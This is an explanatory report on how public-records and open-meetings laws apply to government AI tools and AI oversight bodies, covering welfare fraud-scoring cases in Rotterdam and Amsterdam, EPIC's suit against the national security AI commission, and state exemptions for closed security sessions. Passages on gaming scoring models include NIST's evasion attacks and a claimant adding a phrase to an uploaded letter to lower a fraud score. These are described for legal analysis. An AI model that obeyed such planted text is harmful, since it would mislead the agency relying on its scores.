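# Open Meetings, Public Records and Security Secrecy in Government Use and Oversight of AI

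## What open-government laws require and what security secrecy protects

Open-government laws give the public a right to watch public bodies at work and to read their records. The best known in the United States is the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), a 1966 law that applies to federal agencies. Each state has its own laws for its agencies, counties and cities. All of these laws let officials keep some matters secret, and security is one of the most common reasons.

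Public bodies now use software, including machine-learning systems, to help decide whom to inspect, hire, police or pay, and other public bodies supervise these systems. Open-government laws predate nearly all of this software. An official who receives a request about a scoring model must work out which facts about it the public may have and which would help someone do harm.

### Three duties

Open-meetings laws, often called sunshine laws, require government bodies to meet in public. In the *Government in the Sunshine Act* of 1976, the U.S. Congress declared that the public is entitled to "the fullest practicable information" about how federal agencies make decisions. The Act applies to agencies that, like the Federal Trade Commission, are led by several members. There are about 50 of them, according to *Government in the Sunshine Act*, a guide by the Administrative Conference of the United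 States (ACUS), which studies how federal agencies work. Each agency must normally announce a meeting a week ahead and let anyone watch, though the public has no right to speak. To close a meeting, the members must vote to do so and publish how each of them voted.

FOIA, the federal public-records law, requires agencies to release a record to anyone who asks unless an exemption, a legal ground for withholding, applies. Its exemptions mostly match those in the Sunshine Act, but ACUS points out one large difference. FOIA protects internal memoranda so that officials can argue on paper before they decide. The Sunshine Act has no such exemption because it aims to expose agency members' deliberations. An agency may therefore be able to withhold an argument about an AI contract made in a memo, but have to let the public hear a commissioner make the same argument in a meeting.

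Records requests are also limited to records that already exist. In *EPIC v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia described FOIA as looking backward, to documents an agency holds, and the law on federal advisory committees as looking forward, to notices, open meetings and published papers. The court held that both laws applied to the commission, which advised on AI and defence and had met in private. The limit to existing records matters a good deal for AI, because a request for a tool's error rate produces nothing if nobody measured it.

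Agencies must also publish some records without being asked. The Department of Justice's *Proactive Disclosures*, a chapter of its guide to FOIA, lists what they must post online: final decisions in individual cases, statements of policy, staff manuals that affect the public, and released records that people have requested three or more times. The Supreme Court said in 1975 that the purpose reflected a "strong congressional aversion" to secret agency law. A manual that tells caseworkers what to do when a score is high seems to be that kind of law. An agency might argue that it doesn't have to publish the manual because it concerns law enforcement. A federal appeals court rejected that argument in 1973 for a safety inspectors' training course, because the course was administrative in nature, but a manual for fraud investigators would be a closer case.

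### A city's fraud-scoring tool

The Dutch city of Rotterdam pays welfare to about 30,000 people. From 2017 to 2021 it used a machine-learning model, built with the consulting firm Accenture, to choose which of them to investigate for fraud. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model and examined how it worked.

The city trained the model on people it had already investigated, each labelled "yes fraud" or "no fraud". The "yes fraud" label covered honest mistakes as well as deliberate cheating. The model consists of 500 decision trees, each a short chain of questions about a person, built in sequence to correct the errors of earlier trees. Together they turn 315 inputs into a score between 0 and 1. The inputs include age, gender, neighbourhood, command of Dutch, and caseworkers' comments on a person's appearance. Officials ranked every recipient by score and referred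 the top tenth for investigation, about 1,000 people in an average year. Some only had to send in bank statements, while others had investigators in their homes, reportedly counting toothbrushes. By the city's own evaluation, the model was 50 percent better at finding fraud than random selection.

Suppose an American city, here called the example city, buys a tool of the same design. Its elected council votes on the contract. Its benefits office holds the supplier's documents, some test results and a security report. The office's caseworkers follow a manual's instruction to refer the top tenth. A woman loses part of her benefits after an investigation and asks why the city picked her. The council's vote, her request and the manual each fall under a different one of the three duties.

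### What accountability for a score requires

Her case depends on an automated decision, which is a decision about a person that software makes or that an official makes relying on the software's score. No one can be held accountable for such a decision unless someone knows the software was used, someone can explain what it did, and someone has the power to correct a mistake.

People often cannot tell that a government model has flagged them. Rotterdam paused its tool in 2021 after outside auditors found this problem among other faults, according to a news story republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The Dutch state's own system, SyRI, was more secretive. It linked personal data from many agencies to flag possible fraud, and the law behind it did not require anyone to tell the people affected. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen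 Borgesius, 2021) reports that the government withheld the risk model even from parliament, for fear that fraudsters would learn to avoid it. A court in The Hague struck down the legislation in 2020 as a breach of the right to private life, in part because nobody could verify how the system worked. The court refused to take the state's word that the intrusion was necessary. However, its judgment does not create a general right to see such models, since it was confined to SyRI and also rested on the amount of data used and the risk of discrimination.

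Officials themselves may be unable to explain how an algorithm behaves because they have not tested it. A Rotterdam alderman assured television viewers that neither the data going into the algorithm nor its results were biased, according to the Pulitzer Center. When Lighthouse Reports read the code, it found a script for testing whether the model over-selected people by gender, age or district, and the city confirmed that it had not used the script. No disclosure rule could have given citizens the results of that test, because the city had none.

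Correction can apply to a single case or to a whole system, and Amsterdam managed to correct a whole system. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the city tested its own model on live applications between June and August 2023. The model wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men and did not reduce the number of investigations, and the city shelved it that November. Amsterdam could do this because it had measured the errors. In Rotterdam, the public did not get a full picture of the city's tool until six years after its launch, according to The Markup's *It takes a small miracle to learn basic facts about government algorithms* (2023), yet Rotterdam was still the most open of the dozens of places the reporters asked. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, finds that independent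 evaluations of systems in use remain comparatively few.

### Four reasons for secrecy

Officials who refuse to disclose information often give several reasons at once. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) report in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that New York City keeps details of its school admissions lottery from parents, and that officials defend this by citing both trade secrecy and the worry that parents would game the system. These reasons protect different people from different harms, and a fact that supports one may not support another.

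*National security classification* protects defence, intelligence and foreign relations. Authorised federal officials mark information whose release could damage national security, and only people with clearance may then read it. A city cannot classify information, so when the example city writes "security" in a refusal letter, it is not referring to classification unless a federal agency gave it the record.

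*Law-enforcement methods* are investigative techniques that suspects could evade if they knew them. The Dutch government defended hiding the SyRI model on these grounds. This is the natural argument for keeping any fraud-detection tool secret, but it depends on whether people could use what they learned to evade it.

*Computer security* protects the system itself from intruders, and engineers have traditionally been wary of relying on secrecy for it. The Shostack + Friends Blog (2005) quotes a classic rule from the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder: "The design should not be secret." Protection should rest on keys and passwords, which are easier to guard and change, so that many reviewers can examine the rest. *Secure Design Principles* extends the rule to all software. The rule is a strong argument against a city hiding how its login system works, but a weaker one against hiding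 how a fraud score works, because a list of suspicious signs has no separate key, and knowing the list may be enough to evade detection.

*Commercial confidence* protects a supplier's investment from rivals who would copy its work. Cofone and Strandburg argue that this reason for secrecy is often weak in government, because a city that builds its own tool has no market to protect, and a supplier that builds one to order has already recovered its costs in the contract price. The reason is stronger for a product sold off the shelf to many customers. Their argument is about what the law should protect, however, and FOIA currently lets agencies withhold trade secrets.

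Privacy is separate from all four. Rotterdam gave reporters the code and eventually the model, but refused the training data because it described real people. That was a good reason, but the city failed to withhold the data properly. It sent charts instead, in a web file whose source code contained the actual records, without names.

### Breaking in and gaming

The phrase "bad actors" covers two different kinds of people. An intruder enters the system without permission and copies claimants' files, changes scores or shuts the tool down. She wants server addresses, passwords and a vulnerability, meaning a specific weakness she can exploit. A list of the model's inputs doesn't help her reach the server. That list is useful to someone who games the system, who never touches the computer but changes his behaviour or his data to get a better score without meeting the tool's real purpose. For instance,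 he might keep his savings in cash so that his bank balance stays flat. He has no use for a network diagram.

Machine learning somewhat blurs the line between gaming a system and attacking it. The US standards agency NIST (2025) separates attacks on an AI model from ordinary cyberattacks on the computers that run it. In one kind of attack on a model, called evasion, the attacker alters an input to get the answer they want, which is close to gaming with technical help. Full knowledge of the code and training data makes such attacks stronger, but NIST calls attacks that need little or no inside knowledge the most practical, so hiding the code does not stop them. Many of these attacks require submitting inputs and seeing the answers, which a benefits claimant who files one application and never sees a score can seldom do.

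Gaming has its own limits. According to Cofone and Strandburg, a disclosure seriously raises the risk only when four things hold together:

- the tool measures its target loosely enough to leave room for manoeuvre;
- the disclosed facts are ones that people can change;
- changing them costs less than it gains;
- the change improves the score without making the person any more eligible.

Nobody can change their age, and few people could work out which of 315 inputs to alter, or in what combination. But some signals do pass all four tests. The Dutch government said SyRI might look for signals such as a bank balance that rises sharply within a year or the ownership of several garages, and a cheat could change both. Complexity does not fully prevent gaming either. Uber drivers gamed the company's system without any official disclosure by pooling their observations in online forums.

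### What a public body knows about its system

"The algorithm" is too broad a category for a single decision about secrecy. The example city holds at least ten layers of information about its tool, which differ in who needs them and who could abuse them. The code contains the instructions that run the tool, and the model weights are the values learned in training that determine its scores. The last column gives the reason for secrecy that could plausibly apply to a benefits tool. Every row would be different for an intelligence agency's system.

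| Layer | Who needs it to hold the body to account | Who could misuse it | Reason for secrecy that may fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the system exists | Everyone it scores; the council; reporters | Almost nobody: claimants learn only that the city checks claims | None |
| Purpose and legal basis | Courts and legislators, who ask whether the law allows it | Almost nobody | None |
| Cost and supplier | Taxpayers, auditors, rival bidders | A competitor who studies the prices; a fraudster who poses as the supplier | Commercial confidence, for detailed pricing |
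| Rules for its use | Claimants who appeal; managers who check caseworkers | A claimant who prepares for the checks that follow a flag | Law-enforcement methods, for investigators' tactics |
| Error rates and effects on groups | Voters, the council, equality bodies | Almost nobody | None |
| Input features and thresholds | Claimants who dispute a score; auditors who look for stand-ins for ethnicity | A claimant who can cheaply change or hide a listed fact | Law-enforcement methods; sometimes commercial confidence |
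| Code and model weights | Independent auditors; expert witnesses | A rival who copies them; an attacker who uses them to fool the model or extract personal data | Commercial confidence; computer security |
| Network set-up | Security inspectors | An intruder looking for a way in | Computer security |
| Unfixed vulnerabilities | Staff who must repair them; an inspector who checks that they do | An intruder, at once | Computer security |
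| Incidents | People harmed; the council; other customers of the supplier | An intruder, if the report describes a hole that is still open | Computer security, until the repair |

Cofone and Strandburg hold that disclosing error rates and outcomes by group raises no legitimate worry about gaming or trade secrets. Amsterdam released such figures without releasing anyone's file by running the reporters' tests on its own data and returning only totals. The city's first model wrongly flagged 43.88 percent of the non-Dutch applicants whose applications needed no investigation, compared with 25.86 percent of such Dutch applicants. But among the people it flagged, the model was wrong more often about the Dutch (39.60 percent) than the non-Dutch (33.33 percent). A city that publishes only one error rate can choose the flattering one, so disclosing the underlying counts is more useful. The reporters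 still had to trust Amsterdam's calculations, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

The real disputes are over input features and thresholds. Amsterdam disclosed that its model used 15 features and flagged any score above 0.56. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) prints the whole scoring scheme of a profile for student grants. The profile multiplied a factor for the type of education, from 1.0 up to 1.2 for the lowest vocational levels, by the sum of two other factors, based on the student's age and the distance to the parents' home. A score of 80 or more meant "very high risk". With that scheme, a student or a student's lawyer could work out the score by hand. Most of it is useless to a cheat, who cannot become older and would hardly change courses to escape a check, but a student can report a false address. The case for secrecy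 may therefore cover one input and not the others.

The layers are seldom in separate files. The example city's security report may name the supplier, describe what the tool is for, give test results and list three unrepaired flaws in the server. If the city withholds the whole report because of the flaws, the public can't see the other information either. Open-government law addresses this through segregation, which means separating the parts of a record that the public may have from those it may not.

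## Finding out whether an AI oversight body must meet in public

Anyone who sets up a group to oversee AI needs to know before its first meeting whether the public may attend. That depends on whether the group is a public body, whether it has several members who decide or advise together, who appointed them, and whether the legislature has exempted it. A sensitive subject may justify closing part of a meeting, but it does not by itself exempt the group from open meetings law.

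### Commissions that decide and committees that advise

Under the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*, the Sunshine Act covers only federal agencies headed by a "collegial body" of two or more members, most of them appointed by the President with the Senate's consent. The Federal Trade Commission fits this description. The Department of Defense does not, because one secretary runs it and has no fellow members to deliberate with. Commissioners who want to adopt a rule on AI must therefore discuss it in public unless an exemption applies, while a cabinet secretary can decide on a similar rule privately.

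A body with several members is not necessarily an agency under the Act. The D.C. Circuit (1981), a federal appeals court in Washington, held that a board overseeing loan guarantees for the carmaker Chrysler did not meet the Act's definition. Many AI commissions would not meet it either, because legislators or cabinet secretaries choose their members.

Most of these commissions only give advice, and a different law covers advice. Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) in 1972 for the many boards and councils that advise the executive branch. It doesn't matter under FACA whether the President appointed the members. A group is an advisory committee if it meets all of these conditions:

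- it is a committee, board, task force or similar group;
- a statute, the President or a federal agency established it, or the President or an agency uses it;
- its purpose is to obtain advice for the President or for federal agencies or officers;
- its members are not all full-time or permanent part-time federal employees.

A covered committee must announce its meetings in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, and open them to the public. It must also make its papers available without a request, except those that a FOIA exemption protects. That duty ends when the committee does, and anyone who wants the papers after that has to rely on FOIA. FACA requires a fairly balanced membership, which constrains AI committees because so many of the experts work for companies that sell AI.

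### EPIC v. National Security Commission on AI

In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to study what AI meant for defence and advise the President and Congress. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. Its 15 members included the heads of Oracle, Amazon Web Services and Google's cloud AI business. Legislators chose 12 members and cabinet secretaries chose the other three, so the Sunshine Act did not apply.

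The commission worked in private. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, alleged that by September 2019 the commission had held at least 13 meetings and received more than 100 briefings without publishing a notice, an agenda or minutes. EPIC had asked the Defense Department for the commission's records that February. In September it asked the commission itself for records and for access to its meetings. The commission only acknowledged the request, and EPIC sued 16 days after making it. Judge Trevor McFadden refused to order faster processing because EPIC had not shown that delay would cause irreparable harm, but he told both sides to argue quickly over whether FOIA applied to the commission at all.

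In December 2019, Judge McFadden of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) applied to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (*Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, 2019). The government had argued that the commission was not an "agency", relying on a 1971 appeals decision that reserved the word for bodies with "substantial independent authority". It also said that applying FOIA to this commission would upset the separation of powers. McFadden started from the wording of the statutes. FOIA covers any "establishment in the executive branch", and Congress had used those same words to describe the commission. He said courts apply the authority test to units close to the President, so that FOIA doesn't intrude on the President's daily work, but the government's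 own lawyers had stressed that the President had no control over this commission. The 2018 law that created the commission also exempted another body, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, from FOIA by name, which showed that Congress knew how to write such an exemption.

After this defeat, the government argued that if the commission was an agency, it could not also be an advisory committee, so FACA could not apply. Several earlier decisions of the same court supported this argument.

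McFadden answered in June 2020 that federal law contains two definitions of "agency". The older one comes from the general law on administrative procedure and covers bodies with real power, such as the power to make binding decisions or compel testimony. In 1974 Congress gave FOIA a wider definition that includes executive-branch establishments without such power. FACA uses only the older definition. The commission could neither bind anyone nor, so far as the court could see, compel anyone to testify. It was therefore an agency under FOIA but not under FACA, so it could be an advisory committee even if FACA does not allow a body to be both.

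The government also said that the two laws' duties conflicted, since FOIA protects internal memoranda that FACA would make public. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found no conflict, because FACA's publication rule is subject to FOIA's exemptions, so a body covered by both laws has to meet both sets of duties.

The government's last argument was that the members were permanent part-time federal employees, which would have put the commission outside FACA. McFadden held that they were neither permanent nor part-time, because they served on a temporary body with a fixed end date, kept their regular jobs and met only occasionally. He cited a 1993 decision in which an appeals court warned that FACA "would be rather easy to avoid" if an agency could put private citizens on the payroll for two days and then call the group a staff committee. This may be the most useful part of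 the ruling for other AI bodies, because an agency that wants private advice from industry experts could easily offer them short government appointments.

EPIC won this part of the case through mandamus, an unusual court order that makes an official carry out a clear legal duty. FACA gave EPIC no right to sue, and its claims under the administrative procedure law failed because the commission did not meet the older definition of an agency.

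According to EPIC's chronology of the case, the commission released 105 pages in January 2020 and then more records every month until February 2021. The April 2020 release contained papers from its first three full meetings and the first public information about its working groups. Later releases included emails by Schmidt and other members. After the FACA ruling, the commission held a series of public meetings, and it approved its final report in March 2021. A settlement that July resolved EPIC's claim for legal fees (EPIC, 2021). The commission disbanded in October.

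Levine (2020), in *Increasing Transparency at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, expected the rulings to give the public a clearer view of the commission's final year, and they seem to have done so. But the full commission had already met five times in private, most recently in January 2020, six weeks after the court held that FOIA applied. Openness also did not bring EPIC the policy it wanted. The final report recommended risk assessments and an independent auditor for AI systems, but no binding limits on the use of AI. The decision is also one trial judge's reading of the law, which other courts may or may not follow.

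### How bodies fall outside these laws

The simplest way for a body to avoid open-meeting requirements is a statutory exemption. Congress exempted the Cyberspace Solarium Commission from both FOIA and FACA. A year later it granted a FACA exemption to an advisory board for the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites. It has also given the Secretary of Homeland Security a standing power to exempt that department's advisory committees.

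The Secretary used this power for AI in April 2024. The Department of Homeland Security's *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024) set up a board of up to 35 outside members to advise on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power and transport. It exempted the board from FACA because of "the sensitive nature of the subject matter". The members included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, as well as a governor, a mayor and civil-rights advocates, according to a department press release reprinted by the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2024).

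FACA already lets a committee close sessions on sensitive matters, and companies may well speak more freely about their weaknesses behind closed doors. The board's exemption from FACA went further, covering everything the board did, including general guidance that infrastructure operators would have to read anyway. It also removed the requirement for balanced membership, though the department promised to balance the board regardless. The exemption did not extend to FOIA, so people could still request the department's own records about the board. The Department of Homeland Security's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) abolished the board and seven other groups, effective March 2025.

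FACA does not cover a committee made up wholly of full-time or permanent part-time federal employees, so an agency needs no exemption to close such a committee's meetings. The White House's AI task force formally adopted its charter in October 2026, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). It can meet in private if all its members hold such federal jobs, but it would lose that protection if a company executive joined as a member. The U.S. Code also excludes committees created by the National Academy of Sciences from FACA's definition of an advisory committee. However, a separate section of FACA lets an agency use such a committee's advice only on certain conditions, which include a fairly balanced membership and, in general, open meetings when the committee gathers information.

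Using contractors may offer agencies another way around FACA, and a current lawsuit may show how far it goes. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth commissioned Project Meridian, a panel that is to recommend weapons and technologies for future wars by the end of January 2027. Its announced members include Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey, who both lead major defence contractors. In *Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the watchdog groups CREW, Public Citizen and POGO allege that the panel has already met at least twice behind closed doors, in breach of FACA. Scott Amey, a critic of the panel, says the Pentagon is trying to present it as a "contractor-like service", according to Federal News Network's *Pentagon sued over its Project Meridian advisory committee* (2026). Amey responds that Hegseth's own memo describes a committee.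 The memo seems the right place to look, because a panel that a secretary commissions, with members he announces and a deadline he sets, looks very much like a committee even if a contractor handles the logistics, unlike a firm that an agency hires to write a study.

Officials may also say that a group met only to swap information. The Energy Department tried this defence for its Climate Working Group, five scientists whom the Energy Secretary had picked to write a report questioning the severity of global warming. Bloomberg Law's *Climate Working Group Must Follow Advisory Law, Court Rules* (2025) reports that Judge William Young rejected the defence in September 2025. The group had gone well beyond exchanging facts by working together on the report for the Secretary. The defence is much stronger when a company tells officials about its new model and no group forms a joint recommendation.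 This probably describes most informal contact between government and AI firms, such as the White House's 2026 briefings for AI companies.

Commissions under the Sunshine Act can also do some of their work without a public meeting. A "meeting" under the Act requires enough members to take official action, so if a commission needs three votes to act, a lobbyist can see its members two at a time. ACUS notes that the Supreme Court held in 1984 that members who gather only to receive information are not holding a meeting. All the members of a five-member commission could therefore watch a supplier demonstrate an AI system in private, as long as they didn't start to debate what to do about it. Members may also vote on paper without meeting.

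Agencies often face few consequences for breaking these laws. A court that finds a breach of the Sunshine Act can release the transcript and forbid further breaches, but no court has ever reversed an agency's decision on that ground, according to ACUS. In the climate case, the judge ordered the department to hand over the group's records within two weeks, E&E News' *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group* reports. But the final ruling that the department had broken the law came six months after the group published its report in July 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration’s climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026). The Project Meridian plaintiffs have asked for a stronger remedy. They want the court to stop the Pentagon from acting on the panel's advice while the panel is breaking the law.

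### State councils and AI officers

State law, not the Sunshine Act or FACA, governs a state's own AI council. Connecticut's public-affairs network recorded meetings of the state's AI Working Group in September and November 2026, the latter as CT-N's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Working Group November 16th Meeting* (2026). Connecticut's Freedom of Information Act covers meetings as well as records, and it applies to committees that state bodies create, so a working group of this kind probably has to meet in public. The videos don't prove that it must, because a group can open its meetings voluntarily and later close them. To be sure of access, a citizen needs to find the requirement in the statute.

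Many states are instead putting individuals in charge of AI. StateScoop's *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (2026) reports that states are rapidly creating AI leadership roles, many of which lack staff, funding and authority. An AI officer who decides alone, like a cabinet secretary, holds no meetings the public can attend, so the public has to rely on records requests. A state that replaces its AI council with an officer therefore ends public meetings on the subject without having to claim an exemption.

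### A city's AI review committee

Suppose the council of the example city passes a resolution creating an AI review committee. Its seven members are two councillors, the city's technology director and four residents, and its job is to recommend whether the city should buy tools such as the fraud-scoring model. The city attorney could work through the problem like this:

1. **Find the right law.** The committee advises a city, so the state's open-meetings law applies and the two federal laws do not.
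2. **Check that it is a public body.** The council created it by resolution, which is strong evidence that it is. States differ over groups that only advise, so the attorney should look in the statute's definitions for words like "committee" and "advisory".
3. **Count the members.** Seven people who make a joint recommendation can hold a meeting. A single AI officer with the same job could not.
4. **See who appointed them and where they come from.** The council chose the members, and four come from outside the city government, so it would be hard to pass the committee off as a staff group. If a consultant ran it, the attorney should ask who wrote its instructions and who receives its advice.
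5. **Look for an exemption.** It has to come from state law. The council can't create one by calling the group a "security working group".
6. **Look at each gathering.** If four members watch a supplier's demonstration and then discuss whether to buy the product, they are probably holding a meeting, whatever the invitation calls it.

This committee should announce its meetings and hold them in public. If the supplier's security report is on the agenda, the committee can ask whether the law allows it to close that item. If the attorney is still unsure, it is safer to start in public, because the committee can close a later session if it has grounds to, but it can't open a meeting to the public after it has ended.

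## Closing part of a meeting for security reasons

A public body that must meet openly may still close the meeting for one item if its open-meetings law lists a ground that fits. American open-meetings laws generally require notice, a public statement of the ground and a return to open session before any binding vote. States differ over whether the members must vote to close, who may stay and whether anyone must record the discussion. They differ even more over which security matters count, and legislators seem to have written most of the security grounds with networks and water plants in mind, not AI models.

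### From notice to vote

The Texas Legislature's *Chapter 551. Open Meetings* requires a city to announce the date, hour, place and subject of each meeting at least three business days ahead. In an emergency, one hour's notice is enough, but only if the council must act immediately and the notice identifies the emergency. A ransomware attack, in which criminals lock an organisation's files and demand payment, would probably qualify, but a known flaw in a tool whose contract is up for renewal would not. The Arkansas General Assembly's *Act 505 of the Regular Session* (2025) requires three days' notice of a regular meeting and two hours' notice of an emergency one.

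The notice must also tell people what the body may decide. In February 2026 the trustees of Okawville, Illinois, voted to dismiss a police officer under an agenda item that read only "Personnel issues". In *Public Access Opinion 26-005* (2026), the Illinois Attorney General found that this broke the state's open-meetings law. The trustees had to post a proper agenda and vote again, according to the law firm Franczek's *Update on Recent Binding Opinions Issued by the Public Access Counselor*. A council that lists "technology update" and then renews an AI contract would make the same mistake.

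A public body must convene in public before it can close part of a meeting. In Texas, a quorum, normally a majority of the members, must be present, and the presiding officer announces the closed session and identifies the section of the law that allows it. Texas doesn't require a vote to close a meeting for security reasons, but Alaska does. Members there vote by roll call and may then discuss only the items named in the motion, according to *Description of each exemption*, by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (RCFP).

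The California Legislature's *AB-2715 Ralph M. Brown Act* (2024) lists the people with whom a local body may hold a closed security session: its lawyer, police or other security personnel, a security consultant, a security operations manager, and a few senior officials such as the Attorney General. The list does not clearly include a data scientist who can explain how to fool a scoring model, so a council may have to bring one in as a security consultant. The Arkansas attorney general has advised that even a body's own lawyer must leave a session about personnel, but the state sets no such limit for sessions about water system security.

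Inviting the wrong outsider to a closed session can make part of it public. RCFP describes a 1982 case in which an Alaskan public loan fund let a loan applicant's representatives present at a closed session. The state's attorney general advised that the fund had made that part of the session public and owed the applicant a copy of the tape. An AI supplier that wants its contract renewed is in much the same position. The supplier could more safely answer questions in writing beforehand, or in public.

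States differ on whether a public body must record the closed part of a meeting. The Florida Legislature's *Chapter 2026-120* (2026) requires a body to record and transcribe the closed part of a cybersecurity discussion. Texas lets a body choose between a recording and a certified agenda, a signed summary of the subjects, any further action, and the session's start and end times. Arkansas exempts executive sessions, its name for closed sessions, from its recording rule. If someone later complains that members strayed from the subject, a certified agenda will show this only if the presiding officer wrote it down, and in Arkansas there may be no record to check.

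The members then return to the public session. In Texas, they may take a final vote or make a final decision only in that session. In Arkansas, a decision from an executive session is void if the body does not announce it when the public meeting resumes, according to a note that the state's labor department added to its copy of the General Assembly's act.

### The ransomware case in Arkansas

Hackers broke into the Little Rock School District's files and obtained Social Security numbers, medical and banking information, and student records. The district's consultant warned that discussing the attack in public would put the people whose data was taken at greater risk. State Senator Clarke Tucker asked the Arkansas attorney general, Tim Griffin, whether the school board could plan its response in private. He also asked whether recording the session and releasing it after the emergency would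 help.

Griffin answered no to both questions in a May 2023 opinion, which the legal-research service Ezel reprints in *Can an Arkansas school board hold a closed meeting to discuss responding*. Arkansas law then allowed executive sessions on four subjects: certain personnel matters, state licensing exams, the security of water and city-owned utility systems, and child-maltreatment investigations. None of these covered a school's computers, and the Arkansas Supreme Court had held in 1968 that exceptions must be explicit.

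State law did let schools withhold their security plans and risk assessments, and Griffin thought this covered cybersecurity records too. But a right to withhold a document does not give a board the right to close a meeting where it discusses that document. The two rights are easy to confuse because exemptions for records and for meetings often use similar words.

As a workaround, Griffin suggested that the consultant could email proposals to the members before the meeting, as long as nobody used email to discuss them or decide anything. Members could then refer to the proposals in the public meeting without disclosing their full contents, and the documents would stay exempt. This works well enough when the board has to accept or reject a written plan, but members who do not understand the plan cannot ask about its details without disclosing them.

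The opinion did not bind courts. Tucker later sponsored Act 505, which took effect on August 5, 2025, according to *The Future of FOIA is Here* by Franks and McLeod (2025). The act lets a public body meet in private to discuss how it will respond to "an attack on or other breach of" its cybersecurity, so a school board in Little Rock's position could now do so. However, the new provision does not mention weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet. An Arkansas city that finds a hole in its benefits software still seems to have to discuss it in public until someone exploits it.

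### Whether the exemptions cover a flaw in an AI model

Someone may be able to manipulate a model's output without breaking into a system, for instance by adding a phrase to an uploaded letter to lower a fraud score. For a benefits tool like the example city's, the table applies five states' laws to this kind of flaw and to a server vulnerability. None of these exemptions mentions AI, so the last two columns are interpretations of their wording, not settled law.

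| State | What a body may discuss in private | A hole in the tool's server | A way to mislead the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (local bodies) | Threats to "critical infrastructure controls" or to information about them | Probably not, because the tool is not critical | Probably not, for the same reason |
| Texas | Security audits; security assessments of information technology | Yes | Probably, if a security assessment found it |
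| Virginia (wording until September 1, 2026) | Specific cybersecurity vulnerabilities; protected information that would endanger a system or "software program" | Probably | Possibly |
| Florida | Anything that would reveal exempt cybersecurity information | Yes, if disclosure could help an intruder | Doubtful |
| Arkansas | The response to an attack or breach | Not until someone uses it | Probably not |

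California's exemption, in force since January 2025, covers networks and systems that run assets so vital that losing them would have a "debilitating impact" on public health, safety or economic security. A fraud-scoring tool probably doesn't qualify, since caseworkers could choose cases by hand if it stopped. A model that controls the chemicals at a water plant probably would, and the exemption would then also cover ways to mislead the model, because it extends to how well the controls "resist any interference". The law firm Burke, Williams & Sorensen, in its *Public Law Update*, reads the law as permitting private talks with security experts before any attack happens, which Arkansas's new ground does not cover.

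AB 2715 covers only local bodies. California's state boards and commissions follow the Bagley-Keene Act, which has its own list of grounds for closed sessions. A state AI council that wants to close part of a meeting has to find a ground on that list.

Texas has the broadest wording. Its law categorically exempts deliberation on "security assessments or deployments relating to information resources technology" from the open meeting requirement, so the body need not show that an open discussion would do harm. If the consultant who tests a scoring tool for security also finds a way to mislead the model, the finding is arguably part of the assessment. In 2025, Texas added a narrower ground for cybersecurity measures, policies and contracts "solely intended" to protect critical infrastructure. A contract for a fraud-scoring tool does not qualify, because the tool's purpose is to find fraud. The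 Texas Legislature's *An Act relating to the application of the open meetings law* created both this ground and a matching records exemption, which avoided the gap between records and meetings that caused a problem for the Little Rock school board.

Virginia's wording may fit AI best. *Closed meetings authorized for certain limited purposes*, in the Code of Virginia, allowed a public body to discuss certain protected information in private if discussing it publicly would jeopardise the security of a "software program". An AI model is software, and a trick that makes it give wrong answers arguably makes it less secure. But the information must already fall under one of two records exemptions, so declaring a model's flaws secret is not enough. This wording applied until September 1, 2026, and officials would need to check the version that replaced it.

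Any state or local agency in Florida may close any part of a meeting that would reveal cybersecurity information covered by the state's public records exemption. That exemption covers parts of security reports whose release "could facilitate" accessing, altering or destroying data or technology without authorisation. This describes a break-in well, but it doesn't fit a claimant who uploads a misleading letter through the proper web page, because she has permission to use the page. Florida also protects sensitive software that an agency has produced itself. That might cover a model built by the city's own staff, but it would not cover one bought from a supplier.

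Texas and California allow closed sessions under these provisions but don't require them. A Texas city council also may not close a meeting that the city's charter requires to be open. In Alaska, by contrast, the state Supreme Court held in 1998 that state law overrode a Fairbanks charter that allowed closed sessions on fewer subjects than the state law did.

### How closures go wrong

In Illinois, the Public Access Counselor, who works in the attorney general's office, can issue binding opinions on complaints about closed meetings. Opinion 26-003 of 2026 concerned a trustee's complaint that the village board of Caseyville had closed a meeting to discuss "personnel" and then talked about overdue loans from a local development fund. The board replied that the mayor had misspoken and that the real ground was litigation. Franczek explains that the Counselor rejected this because the board had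 neither named the litigation exception in public nor put it in the minutes. The exception would not have applied anyway, because nobody had sued, the board had not recorded a finding that a lawsuit was probable or imminent, and the members had only discussed their options. The Counselor ordered the board to release the recording.

A council could repeat this mistake by announcing a session on "cybersecurity" and then discussing whether its scoring tool treats women unfairly. It could not justify the closure later by citing another exemption that might have applied.

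A discussion that starts on the permitted subject and moves to a related one is harder to judge. The council of Lebanon, Illinois, closed a session to discuss property it might buy, which the law allows, but also discussed the condition of the existing city hall and whether to renovate or sell it. In opinion 26-004, the Counselor distinguished topics that are "intertwined" with the permitted subject from those that are "separate and distinct". The council could have discussed the old building's future separately, so it should have done so in public. The city had to release that part of the recording and minutes but could keep the discussion of possible purchases secret. The Counselor could separate the topics because there were recordings to review. If a Texas body had kept only a certified agenda, there would be little material to separate.

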